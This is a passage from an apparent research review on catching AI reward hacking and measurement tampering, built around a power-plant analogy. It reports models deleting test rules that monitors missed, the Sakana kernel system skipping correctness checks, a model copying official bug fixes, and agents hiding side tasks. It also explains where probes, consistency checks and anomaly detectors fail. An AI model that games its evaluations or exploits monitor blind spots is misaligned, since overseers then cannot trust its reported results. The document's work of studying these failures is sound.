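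In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a monitor a blind spot. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. It returned both a solution and the code to test it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat in three ways, of which the monitor detected only the first: substituting a test that always passes, deleting the rule against reusing numbers, or switching to an easier problem.

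Without a penalty, the model used the first trick on most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped using that trick entirely but deleted the rule on about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before this training. Since the monitor raised no alarms, a developer could have concluded that the cheating had stopped. Deleting a rule from a test is tampering, so the blind spot here was in the monitor rather than the measurements. The selection still works as it does at the plant.

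*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced this task, instead penalised any edit to the files that held the test and the solution's fixed parts. Every way of cheating required such an edit, so the detector had no blind spot, and honest performance recovered and kept improving. The two experiments used different models, but the detector's coverage is the most obvious explanation for the different results.

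Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model in six toy environments. In one, the model earned extra reward for padding its answers with "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and the monitor detected all of them except "indeed". When flagged answers were penalised, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Across the six environments, discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them also left high rates of undetectable cheating.

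Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties backfire and did not measure how often that happens elsewhere, so these environments are not a fair sample. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 comparison of methods, found that penalties reduced cheating more than screening did, even with less accurate monitors, although some models learned to exploit a monitor's flaws.

A detector that was not used in training may still work after the one used in training has failed. In *hacktrace* (2026), a penalty based on the words in a program worked at first, but by step 240 the model had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, meaning it rated most cheating as less suspicious than honest work, and 46% of the passing programs were cheats. A second detector, not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheats. This is encouraging,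 but it depends on the second detector responding to something the first one missed, which a second consistency check on the same output meters would not do.

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor without letting it affect the reward. They add two sets of parameters to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only one set, which the developers delete afterwards. In the number task, this reduced cheating of every kind to almost nothing. One likely reason is that the model could get its reward through the detectable trick and never needed to discover the others. The method can fail if what the model learns from detected cheating has little in common with undetected cheating, as may be true of hacking a meter and trading electricity.

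In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues consider reward hacking already very hard to remove from large training runs, and they expect this to become harder as models become more capable.

### Two systems that gamed their scoring

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes and repeatedly improves kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions, but outsiders could not reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's apology. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and it had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

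This case involved both tampering and gaps. Avoiding the correctness check was tampering, because it stopped the check from working, while the exploits in the tasks were gaps. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task whose correct answer was always 1. A kernel that simply returned 1 passed the test and ran about 124 times as fast as the standard version. When Sakana's researchers removed all the flawed tasks, their average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49. Not all of that difference was fake, since they also removed tasks where the standard version was merely inefficient.

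*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found two further problems in the same benchmark. The benchmark accepted some incorrect kernels because its random inputs all had similar shapes and memory layouts, which is another gap. It also ran the correct kernel first, so a submitted kernel could return the answer left over from that run. This problem is harder to classify because the comparison worked as designed but compared the correct answer with itself.

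The second case, at the AI company Poolside, was purely a gap. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software bugs, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the public leaderboard. The test environments contained each project's later history, including the official fix, which the model had learned to look up and copy. Nobody had altered the tests, and the copied code did repair the bugs. But the developers wanted to know whether the model could work out a fix itself, and no test measured that.

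Adams and colleagues became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. After they deleted the history, the model looked for the fixes on GitHub, and when they blocked GitHub, it searched web archives and package registries. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced this behaviour but didn't end it. The researchers can't block the internet altogether, because many tasks need it and looking things up is part of a programmer's job. They are now building language-model judges to detect this kind of cheating. The judges work well in early tests but catch only the forms that somebody has already identified.

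## Reading what the model knows from its internal state

If the AI at the power plant orders the electricity itself, the proof about identical readings does not apply to a probe on its activations. No meter responds to the purchase, but the AI had to decide how much to buy, and its activations probably encode that amount somewhere.

In the linear model of the meters, each quantity that a probe can read from the activations adds a row to $H$. A model that tracks only the total energy on the output line adds the row $(1, 1)$, which is equivalent to another output meter. A model that also tracks the amount bought adds the row $(0, 1)$, and subtracting that amount from the total gives the amount generated. The probe then provides the same measurement as a meter on the intake, even if nobody knew that the plant had a second connection.

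Probing the model's internal state works only under three conditions. First, the model has to represent the outcome separately from the readings. Second, the overseer has to be able to aim the probe at the outcome without labelled examples in which the readings and the outcome disagree, since anyone who has such examples has already found the blind spot. Third, the representation has to work the same way in new cases as in the cases used to train the probe.

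### Whether the model works out the outcome

Whether a probe can separate the electricity generated from the electricity bought depends on what the model has to compute. An AI that buys 400 megawatt-hours needs that number to place the order, but a measurement predictor only has to predict the meter readings. If its input lists the fuel burned and the orders placed, it has to work out the amounts generated and bought, then add them. If its input lists only the planned flow on the output line, it can predict every meter without computing how much the plant generated, and in that case no probe could recover that amount.

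For the function that doubles its first argument, a model can predict both test results by doubling 1 and 2, without considering the missing second argument. Roger and colleagues suspect a predictor might take this shortcut on the function correctness data.

The researchers wanted datasets in which a model has to compute the truth before it can predict the measurements, but they concede that no simple test can confirm that a model does so. The closest substitute is to train on the true answers and see how well the result performs. Retraining the whole network this way gives only a loose upper bound, because training may create the representation they are looking for. A linear probe on a frozen model avoids that problem but finds only what a weighted sum of activations can express. At the plant, either check would require knowing on which days the AI bought electricity.

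Other research on code is less informative about gaps than its titles suggest. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) investigates whether a model's internal state gives early signals of whether its code will pass tests. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between internal states and passing. But passing a test is a reading. If all the tests miss the same error, code with that error is labeled "correct", and a probe trained on such labels learns to predict the reading rather than actual correctness. The two differ little when the tests are very thorough, but then there is little need for a probe.

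### Direct translators and human simulators

Even if the AI's activations encode how much the plant generated, the overseer still has to find that quantity among everything else they encode. Christiano and colleagues imagine training a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions about what the model knows. The natural training data are simple cases where people are sure of the answer, such as the early days at the plant, when engineers understood every step.

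At least two reporters would fit that data perfectly. The *direct translator* reads the generated amount from the model's internal state and reports it. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the meters and reports that. On the early days both answer "500", so they have the same training loss. On the day of the purchase, the direct translator answers "0" and the human simulator answers "500". If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower training loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

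The distinction applies to blind spots as much as to tampering. In one of the futures that Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to reveal, the camera works correctly but points at a moving picture of a person.

They also consider ways to make training more likely to produce the direct translator, and find a counterexample to each. One idea is to penalise reporters that do a lot of computation, since looking up a fact should be quicker than simulating a person's reasoning. But if the model represents the world very differently from how people do, for instance atom by atom, translation may take longer than simulation.

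Another idea is to favour reporters that use early steps of the model's computation, before it has predicted the readings. This fails if the model can determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. Suppose the AI arranges in the morning to buy whatever the generators fail to produce. The meters are then certain to read 500, but the plant may not generate anything. A reporter that stops at the earliest sufficient evidence would answer "500" in the morning, and a penalty for using later steps would reward it for doing so.

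Checking answers for consistency across many days seems more promising, because it could expose suspicious patterns. For example, on two nearly identical days, a human simulator might admit a purchase on the day when a seller's invoice is visible and deny it on the other. The overseer might notice that the admissions follow the invoices. However, training against such checks rewards any reporter that passes them, including one that has learned which patterns people look for. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might greatly reduce the computation needed for honest answers.

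A later proposal would reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same reassuring answer whenever things look fine. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can defeat this by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the readings.

Redwood's probe for evidence of tampering learns to detect signs of interference, which a purchase may not show. The probe could still catch purchases if the model represents interference and purchases under a broader concept, such as fooling the owner, but nothing in the training data leads the probe to learn that concept.

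Asking the model directly has a similar weakness. Roger and colleagues expect the question "is there a diamond?" to get an answer about whether people would think there is one, because training text contains no answers that required superhuman understanding.

### Searching for truth by its consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find what a model knows without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No", and trains a probe $p$ on the model's activations for both. For each pair, the probe minimises

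$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Before training, the method normalises the two groups of activations separately so that the probe doesn't just detect which word comes last. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy these constraints.

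Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimize both terms of the loss. Let $h$ be any such feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$. The second term is also 0, because it uses the smaller of the two probabilities, which is always 0.

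For the power plant, the question would be whether it generated 500 megawatt-hours on a given day. A probe that tracks generation has zero loss, but so does one that tracks whether the meters read 500 or one that answers "yes" only on Tuesdays.

Their second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Given any probe and any other yes-or-no feature, we can make the probe give the feature's answers by replacing both of its probabilities with 1 minus their values on every question where the two disagree. This doesn't change the probe's loss under a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities evenly.

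Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. What training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations, so they ran experiments to see which ones it picks.

One experiment tested CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On unchanged text, all three methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The simpler methods sorted the texts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes that did so differed from the rest only in their random starting point.

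Real data rarely contain such an odd cue, so another experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom everyone supposedly copies. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a task about sorting articles by topic, the prompt described only her general outlook, but almost half of the CCS probes still learned her view of articles about companies. Alice's opinion is a fair stand-in for the human simulator because in both cases the probe finds what somebody believes.

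The simpler methods do not use the consistency loss, yet they made much the same predictions as CCS. This suggests that the original results came mostly from the paired texts and ordinary clustering. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that look for a consistent structure in knowledge to have similar problems, because a simulated character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own.

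### Newer unsupervised methods

Later methods apply stronger consistency requirements. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), looks for a set of true-or-false labels that do not contradict each other and the model can predict from one another. On small training sets, models trained on these labels have matched models trained on correct labels. ICM also did well at guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, a task at which pretrained models far outperform people.

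The same paper also tests ICM on a task designed to be impossible, which is to rank pairs of poems by a preference for those containing the word "sun". ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun. Generating electricity is a much more familiar concept, so ICM might well be able to represent the plant's outcome. But "the plant delivered 500 megawatt-hours" is also familiar, and labels based on it would be just as easy to predict from one another.

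*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from preliminary experiments. A 0.6-billion-parameter model assessed solutions written by GPT-5, some of them deceptive. When used as an ordinary judge, the small model was fooled. The researchers then used its probabilities to score how much better the solutions on a topic fitted together than their separate probabilities would suggest. The deceptive solutions scored lower than the honest ones. The judge's failures were gaps, since it couldn't follow the content and nobody had interfered with it. However, the method needs honest solutions for comparison. If every solution exploited the same gap, they might fit together very well.

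Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of such methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tried CCS, several other unsupervised methods, and probes trained on easy labelled questions, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement stands out more to a language model than punctuation or grammar does.

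Each method labeled political statements as factually correct or incorrect. For almost all the methods, the labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes.

Another of their tests resembles the plant more closely, because the training data were 99% or 100% safe. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. No method trained on those data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the bigger model, but 0.67 on the smaller one. The score of 0.87 is surprisingly good for such a remote training task, and it suggests that a general sense of truth can sometimes transfer.

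Combining unsupervised and labelled training sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues are most concerned that a method could find the wrong feature without anyone noticing, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

None of their tasks contains a measurement that an AI has gamed, so the results are about pointing in general, not gaps or tampering specifically. When the measurements have a gap, the feature the method is most likely to find by mistake is the reading itself, because a model that has learned to earn reward from measurements is likely to represent what they show.

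### Lie detectors

An overseer can also ask the model about the outcome directly and use a probe to judge whether the model believes its answer. The question "Did the plant generate 500 megawatt-hours?" is only about the outcome, so the overseer doesn't need to have thought of purchases. Training the probe requires labelled examples of lies, but the lies can be about anything, as long as the probe also works on answers about the plant.

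*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) collects 163,016 conversations for training such probes to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes are false. In most of the training data, the conversation shows what the model should believe. For example, the assistant answers a question, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". The label for that reply depends on whether the first answer was right, which the researchers know without examining the model.

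Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text. They used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, and the denial was true for one and a lie for the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told the lies from the honest denials. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. They note that Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting, and credit their better results to more varied data and to probes that combine information from many layers and words.

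This is strong evidence that activations can separate cases that look identical from outside. It also supports pointing and transfer, because the training data was mainly lies that the context exposed, while the test used lies that the context did not expose.

The probes also did well on AI agents that carried out a hidden side task while working for a user. Their AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of such tasks, while the best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. Hidden side tasks are closer to gaps than to tampering, since they may not affect the score for the main task at all. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers had instructed the agents to pursue the side task, and activations depend on everything an agent has read, including that instruction. The text monitors did not see the agents' system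 prompts or reasoning.

The wording of the question also mattered. On SHADE-Arena, the probe worked with "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" On BashArena, where the episodes are long, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions produced too many false alarms. To ask such a specific question, an overseer needs some idea of what might have gone wrong.

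More fundamentally, the probes do not target statements that are true but misleading. "The plant delivered 500 megawatt-hours" is true even on the day of the purchase. "I completed the task" may also be sincere if training has taught the AI that bought electricity counts. The overseer has to ask about generation in words that cannot also cover bought electricity.

### Probes for shortcuts in code

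*hacktrace* provides the clearest comparison between gaps and tampering. It trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-8B as the model solved programming problems. In half of the comparison, the model could edit the visible tests, and 98% of its shortcuts tampered with them. In the other half, the tests were read-only, so the model could cheat only through its own program, for instance by hard-coding the answers to the visible examples. Such a program exploits a gap because the tests run correctly but do not cover other inputs.

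The table gives the AUROC of several detectors, averaged over problems.

| Detector | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Structural comparison of the code and tests | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| Word statistics of the final files | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to inspect the files | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Best single probe on activations | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The structural features detected tampering nearly perfectly but were useless for detecting the gap, probably because a file that cannot change shows no signs of interference. The probe detected both. But the same model found almost all the read-only shortcuts just by reading the program, so these gaps were easy to see, as a list of hard-coded answers looks like cheating to anyone who opens the file. The result therefore doesn't establish that activations reveal gaps that someone reading the code would miss.

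The probe also depended on labels. The language model GPT-5.4 looked at the programs and the results of running them, and marked which ones contained shortcuts. The probe learned from 15,326 marked shortcuts in the read-only training data, so somebody had already described this kind of gap. The labels also show whether the model took a shortcut, not whether its code was correct. If the model wrote a wrong function by honest mistake and it passed every visible test, the function would be labelled free of shortcuts, even though it is a fake positive.

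The probes transferred unevenly. Probes trained without examples of one kind of shortcut in the program still detected it with an AUROC of about 0.99, but those trained without test tampering detected it with an AUROC of only 0.76 to 0.82. On a different benchmark, one probe scored 0.917, but the one that had performed best in development scored only 0.634. The prompts had also encouraged the model to cheat. Under a neutral prompt with read-only tests, it took shortcuts in 0.9% of attempts, although the detectors still worked well on examples without that encouragement.

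*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) obtained labels without having to judge each answer. It trained one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a detector to tell their activations apart. However, the detector may learn to recognise which version is running instead of whether a particular answer exploits a gap.

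### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof of concept for training models to report their own shortcuts. After giving its main answer, the model writes a second output, the confession, about whether it followed its instructions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line. They explain, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that training rewards the confession only for honesty, and that a model that confesses to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned in its main answer.

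The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes an experiment in which a model learned to trick a weak judge with its main answers while its confessions became more accurate. Nobody had tampered with the judge, which was too weak to recognise the bad answers. The researchers think that models often confessed because telling the truth took less effort than maintaining a lie. Christiano and colleagues had hoped that penalties on computation would favour honesty for the same reason, and the experiment gives that hope some support, at least for the models and tasks involved. Their counterexample, however, concerned much more powerful models, whose knowledge would be hard to translate into human terms.

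Confessions still depend on how well the grader can reward honesty. If it recognises only some kinds of cheating, a model could learn to confess those and omit the rest, as a human simulator would. Most of the failures OpenAI observed came from unclear instructions, though. At the plant, an AI told to "supply 500 megawatt-hours" might buy the electricity and have nothing to confess, because the instruction didn't rule that out.

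For a confession to be useful, the model also has to know what it did. In a small replication, the blogger abhishuoza found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work, and that it was hard to get a small model to cheat in ways it was aware of. Similarly, neither a confession nor a lie detector would reveal a programmer's accidental bug that passes every test, because the programmer isn't hiding anything.

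Even when a model's internal state registers a problem, its replies may not mention it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tampered with models' answers as they were being written, replacing every "the" with an unrelated word such as "canoe". The swaps made the next words harder to predict for all 19 models tested, but fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned that a word had been replaced. Some replies explained the odd words as a typing error or a joke. The rise in surprise is weak evidence of knowledge, because any odd text would cause it, and the models had not been trained to confess. Still, a probe could detect a signal that the replies almost never mentioned.

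OpenAI presents confessions as a way to diagnose misconduct, not prevent it. The same is true of a probe, as long as developers do not train against it. Both can reveal a purchase that every meter missed, but only if the AI knows about it. The table sorts four cases at the plant by whether any measurement responds and whether the AI knows.

| | The AI knows | The AI does not know |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement responds | The AI hacks one of three output meters. The meters disagree, and a probe may also find the hack. | A generator fails without the AI's knowledge. The meters show the shortfall. |
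| No measurement responds | The AI buys the electricity. The meters agree, so the evidence has to come from the AI, through a probe, a confession or its log. | A contractor secretly buys the electricity. The meters and the AI's activations are the same as on an honest day. |

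## Checking whether the measurements agree for the usual reason

An overseer who uses a probe has to train it to detect the outcome, but the available labels usually fit the meter readings just as well. In 2022 ARC proposed a method that needs no definition of the outcome. The overseer first works out why a measurement predictor forecasts good readings on trusted days. When the predictor forecasts good readings on a new day, the overseer checks whether the same explanation still holds. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Filan (2023) introduces an interview about it with ARC's Mark Xu by asking whether we could detect bad behaviour in an AI without knowing exactly what it looks like, which an overseer who has never thought of purchases would need to do.

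### Explaining the good readings

Suppose a predictor is given a plan for protecting the diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. In trusted cases the diamond stays in the vault, and the predicted images show it there. This prediction is very specific because it covers millions of pixels, matching views from several angles, and an object that hardly changes over time.

One explanation is that training rewarded accurate predictions, and diamonds do stay where people put them. ARC instead wants an explanation that refers only to the predictor's weights and the cases it receives. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement and reflect light in the same way from one moment to the next, so the image stays the same. Nobody could prove this about a large network, so ARC looks for an argument weaker than a proof, which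 makes the prediction unsurprising but which further evidence could overturn. In 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation".

In symbols, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output on case $x$, such as whether it expects the diamond to appear safe, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be the average over trusted cases. For a new case $x^*$, the overseer wants to know how much of

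$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among trusted cases. Ordinary anomaly detection tests whether $x^*$ itself looks unusual, which is a different matter. A model can process a strange case in the usual way, or an innocuous one in a strange way.

ARC's main example is a robber who takes the diamond and leaves a fake in its place between two frames of video. The cameras work perfectly and the image doesn't change. But stable atoms no longer explain why, because the atoms in the vault are different. The image stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light the same way.

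ARC then supposes that the fake is a perfect replica, down to the position of every atom. ARC argues that the usual explanation doesn't hold even then, although the arrangement is the same before and after the swap. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. Here an enormous disturbance removed all of them, and the arrangement is the same only because somebody engineered it to be. If ARC is right, the method could catch a swap that no later examination of the object would reveal.

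Another of ARC's examples, which is easier to check, uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider crosses the grid diagonally, moving one cell every four steps. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart on a diagonal. On every trusted run, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, because one glider passed both. On a new run, two separate gliders might hit the sensors 200 steps apart. A successful method would distinguish this run from the trusted ones because nothing travelled from one sensor to the other, even though both sensors work and their readings are normal.

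### Rob the Robot

Roger and colleagues use a thought experiment to describe how the check might work. "Rob the Robot" understands exactly how a predictor computes its answers on trusted cases but knows nothing else. He can answer only formally precise questions, so nobody can ask him about the diamond without first defining it.

Suppose all three vault measurements look good on a new case. The overseer shows Rob the predictor's calculation for the first one and asks him to deduce what it will predict for the others. If the diamond is safe, Rob recognises the step that computes whether it is there, sees that the result is "yes", and concludes that the other measurements will be positive too. If the program has replaced the shine function, Rob finds a calculation he doesn't recognise and can't deduce the other two predictions, which alerts the overseer to possible tampering.

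Rob stands for an algorithm that nobody has written. Roger and colleagues add that the idea works only if the predictor computes the diamond's presence once and uses the result for every measurement. If the predictor handles untrusted cases with entirely different steps, Rob won't understand the honest cases either.

Rob would probably miss the purchase of electricity. He follows the calculation for the first output meter until he recognises the step that computes the energy on the line. The result is 500, so he correctly deduces that the other meters will also read 500, without needing to know where the energy came from. ARC's version is more demanding because its explanation has to connect the plan to the readings, not just one reading to another.

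### Which gaps the check could reach

Mechanistic anomaly detection responds to changes in how the readings came about. Whether the outcome occurred matters only if the outcome is one of the steps that normally produce the readings. The table applies this to several cases where every measurement looks good.

| Case | How the good readings came about | Anomalous? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked output meters | The software displays a fixed number | Yes |
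| Replica in the vault | A robber copied the diamond | Yes, on ARC's argument |
| Bought electricity | Normally from the output line onwards, unusually before it | Depends on how far back the explanation goes |
| Function that doubles its first argument | Doubling happens to equal adding on the tested inputs | Arguably |
| Function that fails only on an empty list, which no test uses | As in a correct function | No |
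| Skipped boiler inspection | The plant generated the electricity | No |
| Hot water released into a river | The plant generated the electricity | No |

The last two rows show the clearest failures. Suppose the owner also wants the AI to inspect the boiler every day. The AI skips the inspection, the plant generates 500 megawatt-hours, and the meters read 500 for the usual reason. An unmeasured side effect, such as hot water killing fish downstream, doesn't change the explanation for the readings either. An omission can change the explanation if it helps produce the readings. If the boiler has to stop for an inspection, skipping the inspection is part of why the plant reached 500, and a detailed enough explanation might include it.

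The purchase is harder to classify. The argument for an alarm is that ARC's explanation has to start from the predictor's input, which here describes the AI's plan for the day. On trusted days the plan leads to burning fuel, the fuel turns the generators, and the generators put energy on the line. On the day of the purchase no fuel burns, so most of that explanation doesn't apply. The purchase is much like the replica, which also produces normal readings from an abnormal start.

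The argument against an alarm is that a shorter explanation, "the meters read 500 because 500 megawatt-hours passed them", covers both days. If the overseer analyses the AI itself instead of a separate predictor, an even broader explanation is that the AI always does whatever makes the meters read 500, which means generating on some days and buying on others. Buying is also already part of the usual explanation if the trusted data include days when the plant bought a little electricity to restart a generator. The case for an alarm seems stronger when the trusted days contain no purchases and the explanation covers the whole plan, but an overseer who insists on both will also get alarms about anything else that is new.

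Whether this check can catch an untested bug depends on the bug. A correct function passes its tests because the code does what the specification says. The function that doubles its first argument passes because both tests happen to use two equal numbers, and a good explanation of ordinary passes would not cover that coincidence. Another function might average lists correctly but crash on an empty one. On every test, it adds the numbers and divides by how many there are, just as a correct function does. The tests never include an empty list, so the bug affects no result and resembles the skipped inspection. If the predictor never computes whether the code is correct, as may have happened in Redwood's data, even the first bug may not look unusual inside the predictor.

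### False alarms on honest successes

Good readings can have many causes, even on trusted days. ARC proposes to handle this by dividing the explanation into parts. In the simplest version there are $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the trusted cases. The overseer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that together they account for less than a small fraction $\varepsilon$. A set of reasons $S$ is then "plausibly good" if

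$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k .$$

For a new case, the overseer finds the plausibly good set that explains it worst. If that set doesn't explain the case at all, the overseer treats the case as suspicious.

Suppose that on trusted days, steam turbines explain 90% of the good readings, a gas turbine 8%, a diesel backup generator 1%, and purchases that slipped through 1%. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, a plausibly good set can omit the purchases, so the method flags them. No plausibly good set can omit the gas turbine, so it passes. But a set can also omit the diesel generator, so the method flags that too, even though its readings are genuine. ARC considers such false alarms mild. Cleaner trusted data could reduce them by allowing a smaller $\varepsilon$, or the AI could avoid them by proposing plans whose reasons occur about as often as they did on trusted days.

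ARC sees new kinds of success as a more serious problem. If no robber came on the trusted days, the diamond was safe because nobody tried to take it. When a robber does come and the AI stops him with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the check may flag the defence as readily as a hacked camera. At the plant, newly installed solar panels could look as anomalous as a purchase. People who have worked at ARC disagree about how unfamiliar a success must be to cause a false alarm. Some expect one if the robber uses an unusual drill, and others expect one only in much stranger situations.

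ARC's suggested remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both sensors respond to the single fact that the diamond is safe, whether nobody tried to steal it or the AI stopped a thief. Tampering affects each sensor separately. So the overseer requires an explanation of why the two sensors *agree*, and counts only the part that runs through the cause they share on trusted days. This lets the overseer accept a clever defence while rejecting tampering. ARC thinks this could work for simple kinds of explanation but has mostly put the idea aside until it knows more about how explanations work in general.

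This remedy can miss tampering that exploits a shared blind spot. The output meters agree because they all measure the energy on the line. Solar panels and purchases both add to that energy, so a purchase has the same place in the plant's causal structure as the clever defence has in the vault's, and a rule that lets the panels through also lets the purchase through. The replica would probably pass too, if it were a single object with the right colour for the camera and the right weight for the plate. The remedy would catch a thief who used a separate object for each.

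ARC has also discussed testing how fragile a plan is by removing half of it and checking whether the predicted readings then contradict each other. This test could distinguish tampering from unfamiliar honest work, because incomplete tampering tends to leave contradictions. It doesn't help with purchases, because the output meters still agree if the AI buys only half as much.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

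The argument so far assumes that if two mechanisms differ, an algorithm can find the difference in a reasonable time. ARC hoped this was true of every pair of sufficiently distinct mechanisms. In ARC's post, Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

The evidence for the claim was that, for every function he knew of that can give the same result by two clearly distinct mechanisms, there was a known, efficient way to tell which one was responsible. But he considered this weak evidence, because the claim would apply to every computation, from number theory to neural networks, and counterexamples are hard to look for while "distinct mechanisms" has no exact meaning. Mathematics also has calculations that depend on a hidden structure without revealing it. For example, calculating a determinant can show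 that a group of workers can all have suitable jobs at once, without showing who should do which job.

Christiano's closest example is the Fermat test for primes. The number 561 passes it without being prime, although better tests can tell such numbers from primes. These numbers are rare, but they become a bigger problem when somebody searches for a number that passes the test and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, most of the results may be composites. Likewise, an owner who asks for plans that deliver 500 megawatt-hours with very little fuel would get mostly plans that buy the electricity.

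If two mechanisms really are indistinguishable, the problem extends beyond anomaly detection. No training signal could produce an honest reporter, because no efficient honest reporter would exist, and studying the network's internals would fail for the same reason. In a sense, the predictor wouldn't distinguish accurate sensor readings from false ones. This seems unlikely for an AI that places orders for electricity, but it may be true of predictors that model the outcome only roughly.

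Christiano offers three fallbacks, all designed to deal with tampering. The first is to make sensors so secure that doing the task is easier than corrupting them. Other AI systems could help look for weaknesses, and reviewers could treat any avoidable oddity in the records as tampering. He is uneasy about this approach because it depends on how the predictor generalises the idea of a sensor reading, and because a world in which the most capable AIs would tamper if they could seems unstable. Better security wouldn't affect the purchase, which doesn't interfere with the meters.

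The second approach is to secure the sensors just enough that nobody corrupts them by accident, and then to detect when an AI tries to corrupt them. Random actions will rarely rewrite a meter's software. But an AI can buy electricity by accident, since the market is open to anyone, so distinguishing deliberate actions from accidental ones is less useful for gaps.

The third is to define what it means for an AI to "know" what is going on, design a method that works whenever the AI knows, and monitor whether it does. This applies to purchases as well as to hacking, provided that the AI arranged them, but it would still miss a contractor's secret purchase.

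### Experiments on quirky models

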